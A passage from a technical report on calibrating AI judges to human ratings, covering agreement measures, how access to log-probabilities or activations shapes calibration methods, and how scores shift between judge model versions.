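# Calibrating AI judges to human ratings without access to their weights, and what limited access means for independent evaluation

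## AI judges, human ratings and levels of access

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of another AI model. Developers, academic researchers and outside auditors use judges because many questions put to AI systems have no single right answer that a program could check, and because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. A judge is useful only if its scores track the ratings people would have given. To calibrate a judge, evaluators compare its scores with a sample of human ratings and adjust the judge or its scores where the two differ. Which calibration methods they can use depends on their access to the judge. Some methods need only its written answers, while others need numbers from inside the model, which companies often do not release.

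The term "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They wrote a set of 80 multi-turn questions, called MT-bench, and collected about 3,000 expert votes on which of two chatbots had answered better. They also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, vote. Its votes matched the human votes more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

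### The model under test, the judge and the raters

In an evaluation that uses an AI judge, the model under test writes the answers, the judge scores them, and human raters score some of the same answers so that the evaluator can check the judge's scores against the human ones.

Either of the two models can be closed, meaning that its developer does not release the weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model behaves) and outsiders reach it only through a company's service. Anyone may download an open-weight model, run it and alter it. When the model under test is closed, the calibration of the judge hardly suffers, since the judge and the raters only ever read the answers. The loss is in what the evaluator may conclude: the answers show how the model behaved on the questions asked, and the evaluator cannot look inside it for behaviour the questions missed. (Whether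 an audit on those terms is good enough is a matter of dispute.)

An evaluator who uses a closed judge cannot inspect it and often cannot retrain it, and its owner may update or withdraw it without notice, as Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLJ Cards*. A researcher who tests an open-weight model with a closed judge has full access to the model but very little to the judge measuring it.

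An AI judge's measured agreement with humans can depend on which humans did the rating. SummEval is a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) rated separately from 1 to 5. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had an open-weight judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, rate all the same summaries. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none.

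The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the source article but hardly at all with the system that had written the summary, which makes them a poor guide for comparing systems. The ratings were not random, since any one crowdworker's predicted the average of the other four at about 0.62. A weak judge does not explain the mismatch either, because the experts' own ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge did, and agreement with the crowd stayed near zero for judges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Narayanan has only this one dataset and does not identify the cause. One difference between the groups is that the experts saw each other's first-round marks before a second round, and the crowd did not. Still, whether the same judge looks validated or useless depends on whether the evaluator hired experts or crowdworkers.

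### Pairwise comparison and rubric scoring

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In direct assessment, it reads one answer and gives it a number. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes both from a newer format, rubric-based evaluation, in which the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 cases and 48,562 such criteria, some of which deduct points. In essay marking, "rubric" has an older and looser sense, a description of what earns each mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) gave twelve judges Brazilian school essays, which are marked on five competencies worth up to 200 points each.

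Comparing two answers can reveal differences that scoring each one separately misses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge on 7,000 pairs of answers. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same mark out of 100 although the reference labels favoured one. When shown those answers side by side, it chose between them 97.9 per cent of the time, with 78.5 per cent accuracy. The survey *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) covers a study in which attorneys recovered the quality order of legal answers almost perfectly by comparing them, but barely at all by scoring them against a rubric. It also cites work on US exams in which a pairwise judge given the rubric did no better than ordinary rubric marking, so comparison does not always help.

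Pairwise comparison also has drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. Judges may favour whichever answer comes first (or second), so careful evaluators run each comparison twice with the order swapped. Judges also tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. Pombal and colleagues found this bias in all the formats, but most strongly in pairwise comparison.

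A pairwise comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is good. This doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better. But an evaluator who has to decide whether an answer is safe enough, or whether an essay is good enough to pass, needs scores on a scale, and Zheng and colleagues expected such scores to change more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

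### Three things called calibration

Calibrating a judge to humans means getting it to rank answers as people do, so that the answers they prefer come out on top, and to use the scale as people do, so that a 600 from the judge means the same as a 600 from a person. Ranking is usually the easier part. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges and people often put results in the same order but give different absolute scores, and it recommends calibrating the scores to a human baseline. Such calibration works only if the raters agree with one another; if they don't, their instructions need work first.

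The third meaning comes from statistics and concerns *confidence*. A judge with calibrated confidence is right in nine out of ten of the cases where it claims to be 90 per cent sure. A common measure of how far a judge falls short is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the verdicts into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

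$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is one group, $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in it and $n$ is the total number of verdicts. A judge that reports 95 per cent confidence in every verdict and is right 80 per cent of the time has a calibration error of 0.15.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges' stated confidence is well above their accuracy. Better judging does not fix this. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared specially trained judges with the ordinary models they were built on and found that accuracy differed but the calibration of confidence was much the same. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) accordingly treats confidence as a distinct measurement problem and reports it separately from ranking. So a paper that reports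 a "calibrated judge" may have achieved any of three things.

### Correlation, kappa and severity

The usual evidence that a judge agrees with people is Pearson's correlation coefficient. Let $a_i$ be the humans' score for item $i$ minus the humans' average score, and $b_i$ the judge's score for the same item minus the judge's average. The coefficient is then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

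The correlation coefficient $r$ runs from −1 to 1. Its formula subtracts each rater's average before comparing scores, so taking 150 points off every essay would not change a judge's $r$.

Suppose humans and two judges mark three essays out of 1,000, and the pass mark is 500.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Average difference from the humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 400, fail | 600, pass | 800, pass | |
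| Judge A | 450, fail | 650, pass | 850, pass | +50 |
| Judge B | 250, fail | 450, fail | 650, pass | −150 |

In every row, one essay scores 200 points below the row's average, one scores the average and one scores 200 points above it. Both judges' scores therefore correlate perfectly with the human ratings ($r = 1$), but judge B fails the second essay, which the humans pass.

The last column shows severity, which Sunkavalli defines as a rater's systematic tendency to score low (or high) relative to a reference. Judge B is severe by 150 points and judge A is lenient by 50. Adding 150 to all of B's marks would correct them completely. Judge A's leniency happens to do no harm here, but an essay that the humans gave 470 would get 520 from A and pass. Real judges commonly differ in severity. In Sunkavalli's panel, the differences reached 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all twelve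 judges correlated about equally well with the human marks.

Cohen's kappa can detect what correlation misses here. It measures how often two raters put an item in the same category, after allowing for the agreement they would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. On pass or fail, judge A agrees with the humans on every essay and has a kappa of 1. Judge B agrees on two out of three. The humans pass two thirds of the essays and B passes one third, so by chance both would pass an essay with probability 2/9 and both would fail it with probability 2/9. That makes $p_e$ 4/9, and kappa comes to 0.4.

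*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior et al., 2025) applied both measures to 54 judges. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, but nine of those failed a second test, which required a kappa close to or above that between human raters. Kappa can also miss an offset in a judge's scores, because it changes only when the offset moves an item into another category. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports several measures together: correlation for the ordering of systems, kappa for the pass/fail decision, and the average size of the judge's error in points, which would show the errors of both judges in the table.

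Raw agreement percentages also need careful interpretation. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-bench, including models from early 2026, and report that "85% agreement" there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can hardly explain all of it. If votes were split evenly between two answers, chance agreement would be 0.5, and 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70. They left ties out of the agreement figure but seem to have kept them in the kappa, so the two numbers probably describe different sets of comparisons. Their warning about raw agreement still holds, but the ties likely account for some of the drop.

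### What each calibration step needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took over from software testing the distinction between black-box access (send inputs, read outputs), white-box access (see and change everything inside) and the shades of grey between them. They added "outside-the-box" access for information about how a developer built and deployed the model. For a judge it helps to be more specific about what the evaluator can get:

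- **Text**: the judge's written answers and nothing else.
- **Log-probabilities**: the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).
- **Activations**: the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes a text.
- **Weights**: the model itself, to run and to alter.
- **Information about training**: above all, which data went in.

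Information about training is a separate kind of access, not simply the highest level. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights may know nothing about its training data.

An evaluator who sees only a judge's text output can still do a lot to calibrate it. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 draft scoring criteria from examples with human labels, kept the drafts that agreed best with the labels, and had GPT-4 revise them using cases of strong disagreement. On SummEval, this raised the average rank correlation with experts from 0.493 to 0.529. The method picks criteria by correlation alone, however, so judge B would satisfy it perfectly. An evaluator can also correct the scores afterwards using only text. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a method in which people and the judge label the same calibration set.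 The evaluator works out how often the judge recognises good answers and how often it recognises bad ones, then uses those two rates to correct the result on the full test.

Log-probabilities allow finer scores. If a judge gives the mark 3 a probability of 0.6 and the mark 4 a probability of 0.4, its text will most likely show a 3, while the probability-weighted score is 3.4. Narayanan scored all the summaries this way. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that some commercial services show log-probabilities for only a few top tokens and others don't show them at all. When they are unavailable, an evaluator can ask the judge the same question many times and count the answers, but this costs more.

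A probe needs deeper access to the model. Radharapu and colleagues trained this kind of small statistical model to predict from a judge's activations whether its verdict is right, which addresses calibration in the sense of confidence. Fine-tuning changes the judge itself through further training on human labels. Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places fine-tuning on one's own data in the grey range. The later classification fits judges better, because a company can sell fine-tuning as a service and keep the weights.

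A judge that was trained on the test items and their human labels may agree with those labels far better than it would with new ones. To rule this out, the evaluator has to search the training data, but Charnock and colleagues list controlled querying of datasets only under the most generous of their three levels of disclosure. Sunkavalli used a partial substitute that needs only text. He gave the judges the first 150 words of essays and checked whether they continued them from memory. None of the 22 combinations he tested was flagged. This suggests the judges hadn't memorised the essays, but a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

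| Calibration step | Access to the judge it needs |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the instructions or criteria in the prompt | Text |
| Correcting scores or averages with human labels | Text |
| Estimating confidence by asking the judge, or by repeated sampling | Text |
| Probability-weighted scores | Log-probabilities |
| Probes that predict whether a verdict is right | Activations |
| Fine-tuning on human labels | Weights, or a fine-tuning service |
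| Checking for overlap between training data and test | Information about the training data |

An open-weight judge gives all of these except the last to a user who can run it, but many users cannot. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card holds. Liu and colleagues noted in 2023 that some models are closed and others need too much computing power to host and tune, and both obstacles have a similar practical result. Sunkavalli's panel included open-weight Llama and Qwen models, but he reached them through Amazon's cloud service, just as he reached Anthropic's closed Claude models. The interface offered no sampling seed, the number that would let someone repeat a model's random choices exactly. An evaluator in that position can use only what the host exposes. The remaining advantage over a closed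 judge is that the user can move the same weights to another host, or rent machines for long enough to fit a probe.

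## Token probabilities and internal signals that closed interfaces withhold

Many services that host AI judges return only the text and withhold the token probabilities and activations that the model computes to produce it. Repeated calls can recover part of the information in the token probabilities, but they can't recover the activations.

### Probability-weighted scores

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, introduced the usual way of turning token probabilities into a score. They had noticed two problems with printed marks. On a scale from 1 to 5, one mark (often 3) tends to crowd out the others. Judges also print whole numbers even when the instructions ask for decimals, so many answers tie. Their method, G-Eval, replaces the printed mark with a probability-weighted score:

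$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is a possible mark and $p(s_i)$ is the probability the judge gives it. Suppose a judge reads two answers and prints a 4 for both, because 4 is the most probable mark each time:

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Printed mark | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
| Answer Y | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.60 |

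The sum for X is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.35. The printed marks don't show that the judge came close to giving X a 5 and Y a 3.

In practice the probabilities of the marks rarely add up to exactly 1, since the judge leaves a little for other tokens, such as a space or a word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the formula that divides by their sum. With $\ell_s$ for the log-probability of mark $s$, it is

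$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} s\, e^{\ell_s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} e^{\ell_s}}$$

If the five marks together hold 0.9 of the probability and the evaluator doesn't divide by that total, the score comes out a tenth too low. The division matters more on long scales, because services that return log-probabilities typically stop at the 20 most likely tokens. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o rates answers for how well they adhere to human values and safety on a scale from 0 to 100, which has 101 possible marks. The paper's formula leaves out the division, which barely changes the score as long as the visible marks hold nearly all of the probability.

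How much the weighting helps depends on the judge. Liu, Iter and colleagues tested G-Eval on the SummEval news summaries. With GPT-3.5, weighting raised the average Spearman rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401. With GPT-4, the stronger judge, the correlation rose only from 0.502 to 0.514. On Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, GPT-4's weighted scores did worse than its printed ones, at 0.418 against 0.446. Liu, Iter and colleagues attribute this to the many ties among printed scores, which they think make the higher figure misleading.

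A weighted score also keeps the judge's severity, so the evaluator still needs human labels to measure it.

The probability of a mark also depends on the text before it, as Kim and Kang (2026) point out for answers in general in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. A G-Eval judge fills in a form that asks only for scores, so it doesn't write an argument for a particular mark first. A judge that has just written two paragraphs ending in "this deserves a 4" will put nearly all its probability on 4, so the weighted score will be almost the same as the printed one. Most of that judge's uncertainty is about which argument it would have written, and an evaluator can see this only by running it again. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so log-probabilities on their final marks would probably be less useful even if vendors supplied them.

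### Estimating the score by repeated calls

GPT-4 did not return token probabilities when G-Eval was developed, so Liu, Iter and colleagues had it score each summary 20 times and used the share of runs that gave each score as that score's probability. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to 1, so that the model would pick each token with the probability it had computed. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) reports the same workaround, with 20 runs at temperature 1 on a scale from 0 to 4.

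The price is sampling noise. If $\mu$ is the true weighted score and $n$ the number of calls, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_s p(s)\,(s-\mu)^2}{n}}$$

The sum in the numerator is 0.3275 for answer X and 0.34 for Y, so 20 calls give a standard error of about 0.13 for each. The difference between the two answers is 0.75, with a standard error of 0.18, so X will almost always rank above Y with 20 calls each. With one call each at temperature 1, X gets the higher mark only 63 per cent of the time. The marks tie in 32 per cent of cases, and Y gets the higher mark in the remaining 5 or 6 per cent.

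Twenty calls are much less useful for comparing answers that are close in score. If two answers like these differed by 0.1 instead of 0.75, the difference would be about half its standard error. It would take roughly 270 calls per answer for the difference to reach two standard errors.

SummEval has 1,600 summaries, which experts rated on four qualities. Scoring them all takes 6,400 calls to a judge with visible token probabilities, or 128,000 samples, 20 per score, from a judge without them. The cost can rise less than twentyfold if the evaluator requests all 20 samples at once, as Liu, Iter and colleagues did, because the service may then charge only once for reading the article and summary. But a reasoning judge generates new reasoning for every sample, and the evaluator pays for all of it.

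Repeated calls to the judge help when individual scores matter, for instance in choosing the better of two answers or deciding which essays pass. An evaluator who only needs a system's average score over 1,600 answers can call the judge once per answer. If the marks vary about as much as they do for X and Y, the judge's randomness adds a standard error of only about 0.015 to that average.

### What vendors expose

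In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) wanted to use log-probabilities to detect unannounced changes in hosted models, so they counted how many services return them. They sent a one-letter prompt to every endpoint (one model at one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23 per cent) returned log-probabilities on request. These included all the available models from xAI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models, among them versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek.

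Providers also differed in how many tokens they returned. Fireworks and Microsoft's Azure returned the five most likely, xAI returned eight, and the others returned 20. Five tokens can cover a scale from 1 to 5 only if each token is a different score.

The 23 per cent is a share of endpoints, not weighted by use. It also understates access for evaluators who use an open-weight judge, because they may find another host that returns token probabilities for the same model.

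At OpenAI, access depends mostly on whether the model reasons before it answers. The company's API reference, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, warns that support for settings differs by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models". Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, was more specific in its documentation from the GPT-5 period: reasoning models did not support log-probabilities, nor the `logit_bias` and temperature settings. (Repeated sampling survives the last restriction if the fixed temperature is 1, which is the value it needs.)

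Switching reasoning off sometimes makes log-probabilities available. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model has a reasoning setting of "none", which is also its default. But developers' reports don't fit a simple rule. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, while models of the original GPT-5 series and the later gpt-5.3-chat-latest returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A post in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, adds that the chat version of GPT-5 did not return them either, although it does no reasoning. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra, released on its interface in November 2026, for demanding reasoning tasks, so the restriction may well cover that model too. An evaluator should send a test request to the exact model before designing a scoring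 method around log-probabilities.

In 2025, Anthropic's service ignored requests for log-probabilities and the `logit_bias` setting, according to its documentation for developers moving from OpenAI's software. Google's Gemini interface had a log-probability setting, but not every Gemini model supported it. Neither company is among the ten providers whose log-probabilities Chauvin and colleagues later monitored.

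Vendors seldom explain these restrictions, but they have an obvious commercial reason. Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers have used log-probabilities to work out confidential details of closed models, including the width of their internal layers, and to reconstruct prompts from a model's output. A list of probabilities also carries more information than a single printed word, which helps anyone training a model to imitate the original. That information is also useful to evaluators, who lose it when a vendor removes log-probabilities to prevent copying.

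### Auditing confidence through the logit_bias setting

Some interfaces hide probabilities but let users influence them. The `logit_bias` setting adds a number the user chooses to a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to check whether a model's confidence is calibrated, with one call per question.

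The method needs a question with two possible answers, A and B. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are their logits, the hidden probability of A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

Without randomness, the model prints A whenever its probability for A is at least 0.5. To test a different threshold $t$, the evaluator adds $-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$ to A's logit. For a threshold of 0.8, that means subtracting about 1.39. If the model still prints A, its probability for A before the adjustment was at least 0.8.

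One such call gives a single yes or no about the hidden probability. An evaluator could repeat the call with different thresholds until the probability was known precisely, but this takes several calls per question. Plaud and colleagues instead divide the questions at random into groups and give each group its own threshold. To find out what happens between two neighbouring thresholds, they compare the groups $G_1$ (lower threshold) and $G_2$ (higher threshold):

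$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{i \in G_1}(y_i - a)\,q_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|G_2|}\sum_{i \in G_2}(y_i - a)\,q_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if A is the right answer to question $i$, $q_i$ is 1 if the model printed A despite the bias, and $a$ is the midpoint between the thresholds.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.9 and each group has 1,000 questions. With the lower threshold, the model prints A 400 times and is right 300 times. With the higher one, it prints A 200 times and is right 160 times. So the model's probability for A must lie between 0.8 and 0.9 in about 200 questions per 1,000, and A is right in about 140 of those, or 70 per cent. A calibrated model would be right in about 85 per cent. The formula gives −0.04 − (−0.01) = −0.03, and the minus sign means overconfidence. Summing the absolute values over all the intervals estimates the calibration error.

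Plaud and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, treating them as if they were available only through a closed interface. The questions came from BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions recast as true or false). With one call per question, the estimate was far more accurate than one based on asking the models how confident they were. Recovering the hidden probabilities from repeated calls took four or five calls per question to match the one-call estimate.

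Temperature scaling, a standard method, can also correct the model's confidence by dividing the difference $z_A - z_B$ by a single fitted number. Fitted on 1,024 questions with one biased call per example, it achieved on average over 98 per cent of the improvement possible with visible probabilities. A user can then set the model's temperature to the fitted number, but this only changes how often the model picks each answer when it samples. It doesn't change which answer is more probable, so a judge that always prints its most probable verdict will give the same verdicts as before.

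The one-call method uses fewer calls but needs more labelled questions. Going by the error bounds that Plaud and colleagues give, cutting the squared error of the calibration estimate to a tenth takes about 32 times as many labelled questions when the probabilities are visible, and about 316 times as many with the one-call method.

The method has narrower uses for AI judges than its results may suggest. It suits pass-or-fail verdicts and pairwise comparisons without ties, but not scores from 1 to 5. It estimates how well calibrated a judge is over a whole test set, not how confident the judge was about a particular answer. The experiments didn't include a real closed service or a judging task.

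To recover withheld log-probabilities, evaluators need above all an interface that offers `logit_bias`, which reasoning models on Azure did not support. The best candidates are models like gpt-5-chat-latest, which accepted `logit_bias` but rejected requests for log-probabilities in a developer's test reported in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. Where an interface offers neither, evaluators have to rely on corrections that use only the judge's printed answers.

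### What probes find inside open-weight judges

Even complete token probabilities describe only the last step of a judge's computation. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Microsoft researchers Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) examined the earlier steps in 64 open-weight evaluators. They asked whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict might still contain the information needed for the right one.

Mukherjee and Sitaram's most striking result comes from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better. Fifty judges compared the answers in both orders, and Mukherjee and Sitaram averaged the two results. The verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, worse than chance. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on LLMBar's easier pairs.

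Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a probe for each judge. They recorded the judge's activations at the point where it was about to give its verdict and compressed them to 48 numbers, $h$. A logistic regression turned these into a probability that people preferred the first answer:

$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training changes only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, leaving the judge unchanged. The researchers split the labelled pairs into five parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other four. The probes reached an average accuracy of 0.846.

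That comparison favors the probe, which was trained on human labels from the same benchmark, while the judges gave their verdicts without such training. The probe could also have learned to choose the shorter answer, which is correct for 79.9% of these pairs.

To rule this out, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, covering length, position, formatting and wording. They then removed the part of the activations that these features could predict and retrained the probes, and accuracy fell to 0.686. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with the human labels randomly shuffled among the pairs, which leaves nothing to learn. Accuracy was then 0.507; a score well above 0.5 would have meant that the procedure itself was producing false accuracy.

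The judges' activations therefore contain some information about which answer people prefer beyond the features on the list, though unmeasured features such as tone could account for some of it. The controls reduced the gap between the activations and the verdicts from 0.39 to 0.23. Part of the remaining gap exists because the verdicts were so poor, since the activations' score of 0.686 is only 0.18 above the shuffled baseline.

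The advantage is much smaller on most other benchmarks. The table gives averages over the same 50 judges. The first column of figures is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only length, and the probes are those without the surface controls.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe | Gain from probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 | +0.223 |
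| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 | +0.390 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.879 | +0.064 |
| MT-bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 | +0.059 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 | +0.015 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 | +0.003 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.647 | +0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 | −0.027 |

The probe's large gains are on the two benchmarks where length best predicts the human label. On RewardBench 2, the length classifier beats the probe, but on JudgeBench the length classifier does barely better than chance. The probe adds almost nothing on Chatbot Arena and JudgeBench, and on HH-RLHF it does worse than averaging the two verdicts.

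Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested two rubric tasks in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, in which the judge scores one answer at a time. Reading the activations gave no advantage on either task. On Samiksha, the average correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judges' own scores and 0.017 for the probe. On Pariksha, the figures were 0.013 and −0.053. They had predicted this, reasoning that a judge can't favor the longer or the first answer when it is given only one. The results fit that explanation but are weak evidence for it, because each test had only 80 human scores and the judges' own scores barely correlated with them either. Perhaps these judges can't do the task, in which case there was no hidden information to find.

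Mukherjee and Sitaram cite better results for single answers from Lai and colleagues (2025), who brought judges' scores closer to human ratings by combining signals from several layers. Mukherjee and Sitaram think that activations help when the error enters at the output stage, and that a bias towards longer answers is only one such error.

Even when probes work, they need new human labels for each kind of test. A probe trained on LLMBar and moved to RewardBench 2 without new labels lowered accuracy by 0.29. Light fine-tuning of the judge can make better use of the labels. In a comparison on three benchmarks with 256 labels, it reached an average accuracy of 0.724, compared with 0.634 for a simpler probe and 0.550 for the unaided verdict. The probe is still appealing because it is tiny (41 adjustable parameters for a judge with 24 billion) and leaves the judge unchanged.

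Access to the internals also lets researchers intervene directly. In 41 of the judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off small parts of the network while the judge was running. Disabling the components most responsible for position bias cut that bias by 33 to 54 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for random components. They could also remove the bias towards longer answers, but this alone did not bring the verdicts closer to the human labels.

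None of this is possible with a closed judge, because the activations never leave the vendor's servers. An outsider can measure how often a closed judge's verdicts match human labels. If the match is poor, the judge's activations may lack the relevant information, or they may contain it without the verdicts reflecting it, and the verdicts alone don't distinguish the two cases. Outsiders therefore cannot test whether closed judges have the gap that Mukherjee and Sitaram found in open-weight ones. The open-weight results don't settle the question either, because most of the 50 judges have fewer than 35 billion parameters and the leading closed models may make fewer such mistakes.

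The length check, however, needs only the answers and some human labels, so anyone can run it. In the eight benchmarks, reading the activations helped once length alone predicted the labels at least 75 per cent of the time, a threshold that Mukherjee and Sitaram call a rule of thumb. An evaluator who finds a figure that high on a test set has good reason to distrust a closed judge's verdicts there until human labels confirm them.

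## What happens to a calibration when the judge's version changes

When evaluators calibrate a judge against human labels, they learn how one version of it, with one prompt, compares with people. A correction that suits that version can be badly wrong for the next. On Brazilian school essays marked out of 1,000, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 points below the human marks, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. An evaluator who kept adding 56 points after the upgrade would have given marks that were still 133 points too low on average.

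### Twelve judges on the same essays

Those figures come from the audit that Sunkavalli completed in August 2026. He pre-registered it, writing down his hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting any data. Twelve judges marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays from ASAP, an older collection. Each judge marked each essay at least three times. The study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

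On the ENEM essays the 219-point spread in severity ran from Llama 3.3, which averaged 30 points above the human marks, to Sonnet 4.6. All twelve judges correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. Trained people differ much less in severity. Two trained raters marked every ASAP essay, and their averages were within about 1 per cent of the scale of each other, while the judges' averages on the same essays spanned 15 to 33 per cent of it. (Eleven judges have more room for extremes than two people. By standard deviation, which is a fairer comparison, the judges still differed 8 to 15 times as much.)

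The panel included five pairs of older and newer versions, and in all five the average ENEM mark changed by more than chance could explain. The table also gives weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Old version → new version | Change in average mark | Correlation with humans | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
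| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

A judge's past version changes don't predict how the next one will shift its scores. Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher. Only two of the five newer versions (Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite) scored closer to the human average than the version they replaced.

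Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity would shift while weighted kappa stayed the same to within 0.02. But no pair met that standard, and in four of the five, kappa clearly moved. He therefore calls version updates "loud", though how visible the change is depends on the measure. The correlation never changed by more than 0.03, and it never fell. By correlation alone, Sonnet 4.6 looks like a slight improvement on the version it replaced. Kappa did not show the change in Llama, staying at 0.38, probably because the newer version's marks were about as far below the human marks as the older version's had been above them.

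A newer judge is not reliably more accurate either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on sets of answer pairs with human preferences. Accuracy changed by at most 0.022 from one release to the next, and none of the nine changes was statistically significant. Accuracy on these pairs doesn't measure severity, because a harsher judge can still pick the same winner.

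Yang and colleagues also point to a cause outside the model, in the program that extracts a verdict from the judge's text. In one of their experiments, the program recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. They had not stored the judges' raw answers, so they could not count how often this happened. An evaluator who keeps the raw answers can at least rule this cause out.

### When the old version disappears

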